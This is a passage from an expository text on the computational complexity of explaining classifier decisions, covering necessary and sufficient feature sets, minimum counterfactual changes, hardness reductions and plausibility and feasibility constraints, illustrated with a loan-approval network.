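The network approves if the score is at least 0. The applicant asked for eight years, which gives 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, a refusal. The length of the loan is a necessary feature, because the network would approve any length from three to five years. At t = 4, for example, the score is 1. Testing only the two extremes would wrongly suggest that the feature is unnecessary, because the score is −1 at t = 0 and −5 at t = 10, both refusals.

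An exact test can use the fact that a ReLU unit's output is zero on one side of a breakpoint and a straight line on the other. The score above changes slope only at its breakpoints, t = 2 and t = 4. Between neighbouring breakpoints it is a straight line, so its highest and lowest values lie at the ends of each stretch. Evaluating the score at 0, 2, 4 and 10 is therefore enough, and gives −1, −1, 1 and −5. The score crosses zero once between 2 and 4, at t = 3, and once between 4 and 10, at t = 5.

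In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can switch on or off at most once as t increases. A network with n hidden units therefore has at most n breakpoints, and n + 2 evaluations are enough to determine whether the feature is necessary. Unlike the test for yes/no features, this test requires the network's weights to calculate the breakpoints.

In deeper networks, the breakpoints of later layers depend on earlier ones. A computer can start at the lowest value of t and note which units are on. Until a unit switches on or off, the network follows one straight-line formula, which the computer can use to find the next switch. It moves to that point, updates the formula and continues to the highest value. If every stop gives the original decision, so does every value in between, and the feature is not necessary. In 2019, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur published an exact method for dividing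 a line through a ReLU network's inputs into stretches where no unit switches.

The number of breakpoints can become very large. For example, a layer of two units can compute 2·relu(t) − 4·relu(t − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. Feeding this output into an identical layer produces two such peaks, and each further layer doubles the number. Twenty layers contain 40 hidden units but produce more than a million straight stretches. Bassan and colleagues state without proof that deciding necessity is NP-complete for neural networks with continuous inputs. These are worst cases, and a trained credit model may have far fewer breakpoints along any one feature.

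Rounding a feature often makes it practical to try every value. A bank that offers loans only in whole years has at most ten other values to try. Income in whole pounds up to £100,000 requires about 100,000 runs, which take less than two minutes at a thousand runs a second. The answer is exact for the rounded feature, but the runs would take days with a model that needs several seconds for each.

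### Why relevance is much harder

To show that a feature is relevant, we must find a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when the feature is removed, because every minimal sufficient set inside it must then contain that feature. This requires searching for the set and running a hard check on each candidate. Huang and colleagues show that the problem is in Σ2p for neural networks.

Membership in Σ2p puts only an upper limit on the problem's difficulty. For a lower limit, Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that relevance is Σ2p-hard for rules in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are lists of conditions joined by "or". The loan rule in this form is "job and record, or job and savings and guarantor". Barceló and colleagues showed how to translate any DNF rule into an equivalent network in polynomial time. A fast method for deciding relevance in networks would therefore also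 work for DNF rules, so the problem is at least as hard for networks.

Bassan and colleagues compare questions about one instance with the same questions about all possible instances. Their results for ReLU networks with yes/no features are as follows, where Π2p is the counterpart of Σ2p with "yes" and "no" exchanged:

| Question | One applicant | Every possible applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
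| Is this feature necessary? | in P | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature irrelevant? | Π2p-complete | coNP-complete |

The last row is surprising because, under the usual assumptions about these classes, it is harder to prove that the postcode was irrelevant to B's refusal than to prove that it is irrelevant to everyone's decision. This is because a feature that never changes any applicant's decision on its own has no effect on the network at all. If a feature does have an effect, it is necessary for at least one applicant's decision, even if overlapping reasons hide it from the one-feature test for others.

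B's missing job is not necessary to B's refusal, but it is necessary to the refusal of someone with a clean record and no job. Changing the job changes the decision in ten of the 16 combinations of the loan network's other four features, so an auditor who runs the one-feature test on a varied sample of applicants would soon notice that the network uses it. As with the postcode, only a "yes" would be conclusive, because the network could still use a feature that got a "no" for every applicant in the sample.

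Relevance is easier to decide when the model is monotonic, meaning that improving a feature never makes the outcome worse. The loan network has this property. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient then takes only two runs, one with all the other features at their worst values and one with them at their best. If both runs give the same decision, so does every combination of values in between. Relevance is still NP-hard for these models because of the number of possible sets, but Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that rules out many sets at a time.

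Suppose the algorithm is checking whether B's missing savings are relevant. It might start with {3}, which is not sufficient, so every later candidate must include at least one other feature. It might then try {1,3}, which is sufficient but remains so without the savings. The missing job is sufficient alone, so the algorithm excludes it from later candidates. The next candidate could be {2,3}, which is sufficient with the savings but not without them, so the savings are relevant. To show that the postcode is irrelevant, the algorithm must continue until no candidates remain, which takes six candidates in one possible order. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, running the model took far longer than choosing the candidates.

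Most networks are not monotonic unless their designers make them so. For an ordinary network, a bank can say on request whether a fact was necessary, but it can't promise to determine whether the fact was relevant.

### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

The definitions so far treat all possible values alike, however unlikely. Watson et al. (2021) and Mothilal et al. (2021) each proposed measures that express necessity as a probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives a general definition for sets of features, which leads to a simple measure for a single feature t. This measure is the probability that the decision changes when t is drawn at random from some distribution and all the other features keep their present values.

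For the applicant who asked for eight years, this probability is 0.2 if all loan lengths from 0 to 10 years are equally likely, because approval requires a length between three and five years. The probability also determines how reliable random testing would be. Ten random lengths would all miss the approval range about 11% of the time. For a yes/no feature, the measure adds little, because the probability is zero if changing the feature has no effect and otherwise equals the probability of the other value.

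The choice of distribution can decide the result. A bank might use its own past applicants instead of assuming that all values are equally likely. However, the definition considers only cases that match the applicant on every other feature, and with 30 features, her own may be the only such case in the bank's records. The probability of a change would then be zero even if the one-feature test changes the decision. Drawing t separately from the other features avoids this, but may combine values that never occur together.

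Sufficiency also has a graded version. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) call a set of features sufficient with probability δ if fixing them preserves the decision with probability at least δ when the other features are random. They argue that the strict definition is too rigid for models with many inputs. In image recognition, a small patch placed almost anywhere can change the result, so a strictly sufficient set has to cover much of the picture, even when the object is small.

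If each free feature is equally likely to be yes or no, A's missing payment record alone leads to refusal in 87.5% of cases. That exceeds δ = 0.85, so the missing payment record is a sufficient set by itself, while the strict definition also requires the missing savings. The explanation is shorter, but A would no longer learn that savings could have changed the decision.

Under graded sufficiency, adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. If A's job is fixed as well as the missing record, the probability of refusal falls from 87.5% to 75%, because having a job helps A. Removing features one at a time therefore no longer proves that a set is minimal, since a much smaller set may be sufficient even if every set in between is insufficient.

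Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for any δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether such a set with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. NP covers the search for the set. PP covers deciding whether something is true in more than half of all cases, which may require counting them. The problem combines both difficulties, and the paper describes its class as beyond the scope of conventional computing.

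Checking one given set is much easier in practice. About 740 random runs are enough to estimate its probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical bound, regardless of the number of features. Sampling becomes unreliable only when the true probability is very close to δ, and few users would care whether it is 84.9% or 85.1%. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore study a version that ignores such borderline cases. This version belongs to a lower complexity class, but finding a small set remains hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a set that is even roughly as small as possible, and its guarantee could hardly be better than that of always returning all the features.

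The problem is easier for simpler models such as decision trees. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, accept sets from which no single feature can be removed, even if a smaller set inside them might also work. They show that finding such a set takes polynomial time for decision trees, and in their experiments these sets were usually truly minimal. Bassan, Huang and Katz report a proof by Arenas and colleagues that guaranteeing true minimality is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

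Bassan, Huang and Katz also find that the problem becomes easier when the explanation covers a whole population. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, an algorithm can find a minimal set of features that preserves decisions with a given average probability in polynomial time, even for a neural network. Such a set may help an auditor understand the model, but because it only has to work on average, it may leave out the feature that decided one applicant's case.

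## What is the smallest change, and why is it hard to find?

The one-feature test is cheap because the applicant names the feature. If B asks instead for the least that would have to change, nobody has named anything and the bank has to search. Barceló and colleagues state the problem as a yes-or-no query about a model f, an instance x and a number k:

is there an instance y with d(x, y) ≤ k and f(y) ≠ f(x)?

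Here d(x, y) is the number of features on which x and y differ. For applicant A the answer is yes from k = 1 upwards. For applicant B it is no at k = 1 and yes from k = 2 upwards.

A fast method for answering the query would also let the bank find the change itself, which is what it wants. The bank would raise k until the answer became yes, which gives the size of the minimum change, two for B. It would then fix B's job at "yes" inside the network and ask whether one more change is enough. If it is, the job is part of a minimum change, and if not, the bank tries the next feature. With n features, this takes at most about 2n queries.

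### Two kinds of model that make it easy

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and approves if the total reaches a threshold. It is a ReLU network without hidden units. Suppose the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 6, and the applicant is (0, 0, 0, 1), which gives a total of 1. Changing a feature from 0 to 1 adds its weight to the total, and changing it from 1 to 0 subtracts it, so the four possible changes are +4, +3, +2 and −1. The largest increase raises the total only to 5, still below the threshold. The two largest together raise it to 8, so at least two features must change for the applicant to be approved.

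Sorting works because the gains add up and none depends on the others. No set of k changes can gain more than the k largest gains combined, so if those fail, every other set of k changes fails too. The method finds one minimum change and may miss others. In this example, changing features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3 would also have been enough.

In the loan network, the gains do depend on one another. B's final sum stays at −1 whichever single feature changes, so sorting the features by their effect gives no lead. Yet the loan rule also has a linear form:

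approve if 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5

B's total is 0. The largest gains are 3 for the job and 2 for the payment record, which together exactly reach the threshold of 5. A's total is 4, so changing either the payment record or the savings is enough. The two models make identical decisions, so the difficulty of finding the smallest change depends on how a model is written as well as on what it decides. Most networks have no equivalent linear model.

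The smallest change is also easy to find in a decision diagram. This is a flow chart in which each node tests one feature and has one branch for "yes" and one for "no". Each path ends at a leaf, which gives the decision. A decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin. The loan rule needs four tests. The first is for a job, and applicants without one are refused. The second is for a clean record, and applicants with one are approved. The third is for savings, and applicants without them are refused. The fourth is for a guarantor, and applicants are approved if they have one and refused if they don't.

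Barceló and colleagues work from the leaves upwards and label each node with the fewest changes needed to reach the wanted decision from there. A leaf with the wanted decision gets 0 and any other leaf gets infinity. For every other node, they take the number at the end of each branch, add 1 if the applicant would have to change the tested feature to go that way, and keep the smaller result.

| Test | Applicant A | Applicant B |
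|---|---|---|
| guarantor | 0 | 1 |
| savings | 1 | 2 |
| payment record | 1 | 1 |
| job | 1 | 2 |

At B's payment record, for example, getting a clean record requires a change of 1 and leads to approval, while continuing without one requires a change of 2 later, so the node gets the smaller value, 1. The job is the first test, so its row contains the answers.

The running time is proportional to the size of the diagram. The method only works if no path tests the same feature twice, because otherwise it could treat B as having a guarantor at one node and not having one at another. It also doesn't solve the problem for networks. If every network could be translated quickly into such a diagram, the minimum-change query would be fast for networks too, and the following proof makes that very unlikely.

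### The proof from vertex cover

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices is an NP-complete problem. To prove that the minimum-change query is hard for networks, it is enough to show how to translate any graph quickly into a network whose minimum change is the smallest vertex cover. A fast method for finding the minimum change would then also solve vertex cover quickly.

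One hidden layer is enough for the translation. Each vertex becomes a yes/no feature, and each edge between two vertices u and v becomes a hidden unit:

relu(1 − xu − xv)

The unit for each edge outputs 1 if the features for both of its vertices are 0, and 0 otherwise. The network approves when the units' outputs add up to 0. The applicant's features are all 0, so the network refuses the applicant if the graph has any edges. Changing a feature to 1 means choosing its vertex, and the network approves exactly when the chosen vertices touch every edge.

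Suppose a graph has four vertices, a, b, c and d, and edges ab, bc, ca and cd. We can think of the vertices as documents and each edge as a lender's check, which the applicant can pass with either document the edge connects.

| Features changed | ab | bc | ca | cd | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | refuse |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| a, b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
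| a, c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| a, b, d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |

No single change is enough, because a, b and c form a triangle and each vertex misses the side opposite it. The minimum is therefore two changes, either a and c or b and c. Changing a, b and d also brings approval, and undoing any one of the three brings back the refusal, so they form a contrastive set, though not a minimum change.

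In their appendix, Barceló and colleagues use a longer construction. They first write the graph as a logical formula, which in this example is (a or b) and (b or c) and (c or a) and (c or d). They then apply a general procedure that turns any logical circuit into a ReLU network. It replaces NOT with relu(1 − x), replaces an AND of n inputs with relu(sum − (n − 1)), and builds OR out of NOT and AND. Each OR takes three layers, a fourth layer joins the four conditions with AND, and the output unit follows.

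The first two of those layers compute relu((1 − a) + (1 − b) − 1), which equals the edge unit relu(1 − a − b). The general procedure is useful because the paper's other hardness proofs also need it. The direct version shows that one hidden layer is enough to make the problem NP-complete, whereas sorting solves it when there is no hidden layer.

The vertex-cover network is also monotonic, since changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn an approval into a refusal. Finding the smallest change is therefore NP-hard even for monotonic models, although checking a sufficient set takes only two runs on them. A survey by Artelt and colleagues lists monotonic models as solvable in polynomial time, citing Marques-Silva and others (2021). Unless P equals NP, that can only be true of finding a contrastive set, such as a, b and d, not the smallest one.

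### How other queries and models compare

Barceló and colleagues use complexity to give a precise meaning to the common belief that some models are easier to interpret than others. They call one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given query, if the query is in a lower complexity class for that type. These are their results for yes/no features:

| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
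|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes alter the decision? | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | in P | Σ2p-complete |

Checking a sufficient set is easy on a diagram because one can delete the branches that the fixed values rule out and see whether all the leaves that can still be reached agree. On a linear model, it is enough to set the free features to their most favourable values, then to their least favourable ones, and see whether the decision changes.

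The bottom-left entry is the most surprising, because the query is NP-complete even for decision trees, which many people regard as self-explanatory. The tests on the path to B's refusal always form a sufficient set, but a much smaller set may exist, and finding the smallest is hard. By contrast, a single pass over the same tree finds the smallest change.

ReLU networks show the same difference at a higher level of complexity. Checking a candidate change takes one run of the network, but checking a candidate sufficient set is already coNP-complete. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a refusal is therefore easier than finding the fewest facts that guaranteed it, though both are hard.

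Replacing the network with a group of simple models doesn't necessarily make the smallest change easier to find. According to the survey by Artelt and colleagues, the minimum-change query is NP-complete for ensembles of linear models and for ensembles of decision diagrams. It is NP-hard for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees, such as boosted trees, which are commonly used for data such as credit records.

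### Shallow and deep networks

Since one hidden layer is enough for NP-completeness, the standard complexity classes can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterised complexity, which treats k as a small number and studies how the running time depends on it. For vertex cover, one method takes time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph. If k is 10, 2^k is about a thousand, however large the graph is. For other problems, such as finding k vertices that are all joined to one another, researchers believe that no such method exists and that the running time must grow with the size of the graph raised to a power that increases with k.

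Theorists sort these harder problems into hierarchies of classes. The hierarchy used here, W(Maj), is named after circuits made of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Higher classes roughly correspond to circuits with more layers. Barceló and colleagues prove that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the minimum-change query is at least as hard as every problem in class t and belongs to class 3t + 7.

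For t = 1, this puts the query for six-layer networks in class 10. For t = 11, it makes the query for 36-layer networks at least as hard as every problem in class 11. If class 11 contains problems that class 10 doesn't, the query is harder for 36-layer networks than for six-layer ones. In general, the comparison is between networks with 3t + 3 layers and networks with 9t + 27.

This depends on the assumption that each class in the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one below, which nobody has proved. The theorem also covers only networks whose weights have a number of digits that grows at most logarithmically with the number of units. The gap between 6 and 36 comes from translating between circuits and networks, which adds layers in both directions, so it may not mark a real threshold. The theorem doesn't help a bank choose between three layers and five.

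### How close a fast method can get

If the exact minimum is too hard to find, the bank might settle for a change guaranteed to be at most twice as large as necessary. For the vertex-cover networks, it can do this by picking any unit that still outputs 1, changing both of its features, and repeating until the network approves. The edges picked never share a vertex, and every vertex cover needs at least one end of each, so the result is at most twice the minimum. In the example with four edges, starting with ab leaves only cd, so the bank changes all four features when two would have been enough.

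Not every network allows such a guarantee. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studies the smallest change an attacker can make to an image so that a network classifies it differently. Its proof uses the set cover problem, the task of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. The network in the proof has a feature for each set and a hidden unit for each element, and its output changes when the chosen sets contain all the elements. Vertex cover is the special case of set cover where every element belongs to exactly two sets.

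Earlier work showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set cover within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of elements. Weng and colleagues conclude that the same limit applies to approximating the smallest change for a network with n hidden units. This factor grows slowly and is about 7 when n is 1,000.

In 2026, Artelt and colleagues added a theorem that looks far stronger. They prove that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^(p(n)) of the best one, where n is the number of units and p is any polynomial. This holds even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. With 100 units and p(n) = n, the factor is more than 10^30. But if a network has 30 yes/no features, every change flips between 1 and 30 of them, so the largest change is at most 30 times the smallest. The theorem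 therefore can't be about the number of changed features alone.

They minimise the combined quantity from Wachter and colleagues, which is the squared error of the output plus λ times the cost of the change. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether each variable can be made true or false so that every clause in a list holds. An example of a clause is "not x1, or x2, or not x3".

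The network has two features for each variable, one meaning "true" and the other "false". It has a hidden unit for each clause, which outputs 0 if the clause holds and a large number M if it fails. It also has a hidden unit for each variable, which outputs M if both of that variable's features are 1. The network adds up these outputs, and the target is 0. The sum is 0 if every clause holds and no variable has both features set to 1. Otherwise, it is at least M.

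Suppose there are ten features, each changed feature adds 1 to the total, λ is 1, and somebody claims to have a fast method that always returns a total within a factor of 1,000 of the smallest. We set M to 101. If all the clauses can hold together, some change reaches the target with a total of at most 10, so the method must return a total of at most 10,000. A change that misses the target has a squared error of at least 101², or 10,201. The method therefore has to hit the target, which solves the 3-SAT problem. For a larger factor, we choose a larger M, which takes only a few more digits to write down.

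The exponential factor therefore comes from the penalty for missing the target. The theorem shows that it is hard to find any change that works, but it does not establish how much larger than necessary a working change would be. Artelt and colleagues prove the same result for sums of decision trees, where a small tree replaces each clause's hidden unit, and for nearest-neighbour models, where eight stored examples replace it.

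### When the bank already knows an approved case

A bank normally has approved loan applicants on file, and it can check that the current network still approves one of them by running it once. Giving B all of that applicant's values is a counterfactual that requires no search, although B may not be able to make those changes. With 30 yes/no features, this counterfactual changes at most 30 of them and the smallest one changes at least one, so it changes at most 30 times as many features as the smallest. The exponential barrier no longer applies because its proof relies on the 3-SAT clauses being hard to solve, and an instance that reaches the target in that network already solves them.

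The bank can then shrink the change by undoing one part at a time and keeping each reversal that leaves the applicant approved. Suppose the approved applicant has a job, a clean record, savings and a guarantor. If the bank tries to undo the guarantor first, then the savings, the record and the job, it takes four runs and ends with the job and the record. If it starts with the record, it also takes four runs but ends with the job, the savings and the guarantor.

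On a monotonic model, this procedure always ends in a contrastive set. On other models, the result may contain a smaller change that also works, because undoing two changes together may work even when undoing either one alone fails.

Even a contrastive set can be much larger than the minimum. Suppose a vertex-cover network has 30 features, with one central vertex joined to the 29 others. Changing the central feature alone brings approval. But if the bank starts from an applicant with all 30 features at 1 and undoes the central one first, it can't undo any of the other 29 without losing approval. Trying all 30 single changes would find the minimum here, but this doesn't help when the minimum contains many features.

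Finding the exact smallest change is still NP-hard when an approved case is known, because every vertex-cover network approves the applicant whose features are all 1. The ln n limit on approximation also remains, because choosing every set is always a valid set cover and so gives a known approved case.

The limit for general networks is probably higher than ln n. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) uses a generalisation of set cover in which a circuit of AND and OR gates must output 1 with as few inputs as possible set to 1. For a problem about training networks, this raises the approximation factor that fast methods cannot guarantee from roughly a logarithm to one that eventually exceeds any fixed power of the logarithm. Setting every input to 1 makes such a circuit output 1 if any setting does, so an approved case is always known here too.

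Barceló and colleagues' procedure for turning circuits into networks keeps the inputs the same, so the circuit problem carries over to counterfactuals. For an arbitrary network with a known approved case, the best factor a fast method can guarantee therefore lies between the limit for these circuits and the number of features.

### Trained networks and numeric features

The networks in these proofs encode graphs or lists of clauses, and training on loan data would not produce them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge worst-case analysis as a limitation of their work, and Artelt and colleagues call for research on the average case.

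Weng and colleagues experimented on trained networks that recognise handwritten digits and have only 20 units in each layer, small enough for an exact solver to find the smallest alteration that changes the classification. They measured an alteration by the largest change to any pixel. Over 100 images, a standard attack, which searches without any guarantee of finding the minimum, found alterations that were on average about 4% larger than the exact minimum for two layers and 19% larger for three. These networks are much too small to settle how close such searches come in general, but the search came far closer here than the worst case would suggest.

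The main purpose of their paper was to compute lower bounds quickly. A lower bound is a size below which no change can work. It allows a guarantee for an individual case, even though no fast method can give a good guarantee for every network. If no change smaller than 3 can work and a search has found one of size 6, then the change found is at most twice the minimum.

How useful this is depends on the gap between the lower bound and the attack's result. On the small networks, the bound was between a third and two-fifths of the exact minimum. On larger networks, where the exact minimum was too hard to compute, the attack's result was about four times the bound for a two-layer digit network and about 16 times for a seven-layer network that classifies colour photographs. The ln n limit also applies to lower bounds, because if a bound were always within a certain factor of the minimum, multiplying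 it by that factor would give an equally good upper estimate.

Most of the theory also assumes yes/no features, and Artelt and colleagues describe the continuous case as largely unexplored. But Weng and colleagues extend their limit to numeric features when the size of a change is measured as the sum of the absolute changes to each feature. The distance measure can determine whether the problem is easy or hard, as research shows for nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case by a majority vote among the k stored examples most similar to it.

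*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) proves that for numeric features and a fixed k, finding the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance takes polynomial time. The problem is NP-complete if distance is the sum of absolute differences, or if the features are yes/no. Even so, for k = 1, general-purpose solvers computed explanations that are NP-hard to compute in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

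Artelt and colleagues note that, for neural networks with numeric features, it is still unclear how close gradient search comes to the best possible counterfactual.

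## Asking for changes that are plausible, feasible and lasting

Even if a bank could always find the minimum change, it might not help the applicant. The changed application might describe someone who is very unlikely to exist, or it might require her to be younger. She might also spend a year making the change, then be refused again because the bank has retrained its network. Researchers try to prevent these failures by adding conditions to the search. Some conditions narrow the search, while others make an easy problem hard.

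Unrealistic counterfactuals can resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to fool a network, like the digit images in the study by Weng and colleagues. Attacks and counterfactual searches both look for the smallest alteration that changes the output, but an attacker wants the altered image to look the same to a person, while an applicant needs a real difference in her circumstances. If changing 30 entries by a few pounds each reversed a refusal, an auditor would learn that the network is unreliable, but the applicant wouldn't learn how to become creditworthy. Penalizing the number of changed features discourages such scattered alterations, but the search could still change one feature to an absurd value.

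### Plausibility as a second function

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, add a function π that outputs 1 for plausible inputs and 0 for all others. The minimum-change query becomes:

is there an instance y with d(x, y) ≤ k, f(y) ≠ f(x) and π(y) = 1?

In practice, π is often another trained model, which estimates whether an input resembles real cases.

Suppose that nobody in the bank's records has a job and a clean payment record but no savings, and that π rejects only this combination. B's minimum change, a job and a clean record, produces that combination. B's smallest plausible counterfactual therefore takes three changes: a job, savings, and either a clean record or a guarantor. A still needs only one change, but it has to be savings, because a clean record would also produce the rejected combination.

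The condition can also change the answer to a necessity question. A's payment record was necessary to the refusal, but changing it alone no longer gives a plausible approval. If A disputes the record, the bank should ignore π, because the record may turn out to be clean, in which case π wrongly rules out A's true file.

Sufficient sets change too, because they now have to guarantee the decision only for plausible instances. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give the example of a model that uses only feature 1, in a population where everyone with feature 1 also has feature 2. For someone with neither, the lack of feature 2 is a minimal sufficient set, even though the model ignores feature 2. Cooper and Amgoud remove such explanations by keeping only those that apply to the widest range of cases, which makes an explanation much harder to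 find. Checking only a sample of cases greatly reduces the computation, but the explanations for different cases may then be inconsistent.

### What plausibility costs

Checking a proposed counterfactual remains cheap, since it takes one run of the model and one of π. Finding the smallest one can become much harder. When π is a ReLU network, Amir and colleagues obtain these results for yes/no features:

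| Query | Linear model, any input | Linear model, plausible inputs only | Decision diagram, any input | Decision diagram, plausible inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes alter the decision? | in P | NP-complete | in P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | in P | Σ2p-complete | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

The vertex-cover example from the previous section shows why the first query becomes hard. Suppose a linear model approves anyone with at least one feature at 1, and an applicant's features are all 0. Changing any one feature is then enough for approval. But suppose π accepts only the applicant's present file and files whose features at 1 form a vertex cover, which a ReLU network can check. Finding the smallest plausible change that leads to approval now means finding a smallest vertex cover. In the graph with edges ab, bc, ca and cd,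 the minimum rises from one change to two.

All the difficulty here comes from π. Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a model with π is at least as hard as explaining π itself. When the model is also a ReLU network, the minimum-change query is NP-complete with or without π.

A simpler π doesn't necessarily help. Amir and colleagues show that the query is NP-complete even when the model and π are both linear. Suppose four features have weights 3, 5, 8 and 9, and the applicant has none of them. The model approves a total of at least 13, and π accepts a total of at most 13, so the chosen weights must add up to exactly 13. Sorting by weight picks 9 and 8, which gives 17 and fails the plausibility test. Only 5 and 8 work. Finding numbers that add up to an exact target is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Sorting worked before because a larger gain was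 never worse, but with π a larger gain can push the total over the limit.

In this construction, it is hard to find any plausible counterfactual, not just the smallest one. But subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If both functions use whole-number weights of moderate size, as a points-based credit scorecard does, a computer can build a table of the pairs of totals the features can produce and the fewest changes each pair requires. With 30 features and totals up to 1,000 in each function, the table has about 30 million entries, which is manageable.

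The problem remains easy for decision trees if π is also a tree. The computer pairs each path to the wanted decision with each path in π that leads to acceptance. If the two paths don't contradict each other, it counts the features that the applicant would have to change to follow both. Two trees with 100 leaves each give at most 10,000 pairs.

Amir and colleagues state this result for all decision diagrams in which no path tests a feature twice, but their proof works only for trees. The proof merges the two diagrams and deletes any test that repeats an earlier one. When branches rejoin, different paths can reach the same test with different earlier answers, so there may be no single correct way to delete it. The 3-SAT problem provides a counterexample. If each variable has a separate copy for every clause that contains it, one small diagram can check that every clause holds, and another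 can check that all copies of each variable agree. An instance that satisfies both diagrams solves the 3-SAT problem, so finding one is NP-hard.

The version of π that takes the least computation accepts only past applicants. The bank picks the approved past applicant closest to B, which takes one run for each applicant on file. The result is certain to be realistic, but it may require far more changes than a plausible combination that is not on file.

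### Fixed features and allowed directions

A plausible counterfactual can still be impossible for a particular person. Many 25-year-olds have loans, so a counterfactual in which the applicant is 25 is plausible, but a 40-year-old can't become 25. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair Recourse for All* that explanations are unfair as well as impractical if the smallest change for members of some group tends to involve age or educational background.

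The simplest conditions apply to one feature at a time:

- y_i = x_i for every fixed feature i, such as date of birth
- y_j ≥ x_j for every feature j that can only rise, such as age

These conditions shrink the search. If 10 of 30 yes/no features are fixed, about a million combinations remain instead of a billion. Checking whether a change obeys the conditions doesn't require running the model. The search stays easy for linear models because the bank can drop the forbidden changes and sort the rest. In a decision diagram, the bank can give each forbidden branch an infinite weight. For ReLU networks, the problem remains NP-complete in the worst case.

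The conditions can also prevent the bank from using a known approved case as a fallback. Suppose a network approves everyone born before 1960, and approves younger people only if their other features satisfy a long list of 3-SAT clauses. The bank can easily name an approved applicant, but to find any feasible change for an applicant born in 1990, it would have to solve the 3-SAT problem. An approved case is useful only if it matches the applicant on the fixed features and differs from her only in allowed directions.

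Monotonic models avoid this problem. The bank sets every feature that the applicant can change to its best allowed value and runs the model once. If the result is a refusal, no feasible change would bring approval. Suppose B can't work because of an illness. The loan network still refuses B with a clean record, savings and a guarantor but no job, so the bank can truthfully tell B that no change B can make would bring approval. If the result is an approval, the bank can shrink the change by undoing one part at a time.

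Rules that link features can make the search harder, just as π can. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a certain number of documents, but some pairs of documents cannot both be held, such as proof of employment and proof of unemployment. Finding enough documents with no excluded pair is the independent set problem, which is NP-complete. It is therefore hard to find any feasible approval, even though the model only counts documents and each rule involves only two.

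Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, test both kinds of rule. Their system is a neural network that generates counterfactuals, with fixed features copied over from the original case and penalties for breaking the other rules. One version learns that age can't fall, and the other also learns that more education means a higher age. On Folktables, a set of US census data on which the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, they compared it with nine earlier methods, one of them in two versions. The results for three of the methods were:

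| Method | Obeyed the age rule | Obeyed the age and education rule | Average number of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCx | 91.04% | 84.32% | 4.5 and 5.0 |
| DiCE, random search | 8.02% | 10.01% | 1.5 |
| FACE | 4.07% | 4.43% | 5.2 |

The last column gives two figures for FCx, one for each version. The best earlier method also had a separate version for each rule, and these scored 81.33% and 67.95%. All of FCx's counterfactuals changed the model's prediction, compared with 93.24% of DiCE's.

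About one in eleven of FCx's Folktables counterfactuals still made the person younger, although the paper describes the method as guaranteeing feasibility. FCx penalizes such violations but doesn't forbid them. A program can enforce "age can't fall" exactly by comparing the two ages and discarding any candidate that lowers the original. The low scores of DiCE and FACE therefore reflect searches that don't apply the rule more than any difficulty in applying it. FCx also changes about three times as many features as DiCE, so a person acting on its counterfactuals would have more changes to make.

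### When one change causes another

Feasibility rules define which changed files are acceptable, but they don't predict what will happen when a person acts. Karimi and colleagues propose searching over interventions, which are actions that set some features to new values and let the effects spread to others. They calculate these effects with a causal model, a set of equations that describe how the features affect one another.

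Suppose a lender calculates a score from income and savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves at 62:

score = income + 4 · savings

An applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 5, so her score is 50. If savings stay the same, she needs an income of 42. But suppose that people save part of any extra income:

savings = 0.25 · income + u

Here u stands for everything else that affects her savings. Her present figures give u = 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, and the method assumes that u stays fixed. If she raises her income to 36, her savings become 9 − 2.5 = 6.5, and her score becomes 36 + 26 = 62. A raise of £6,000 is therefore enough, while the ordinary counterfactual requires £12,000.

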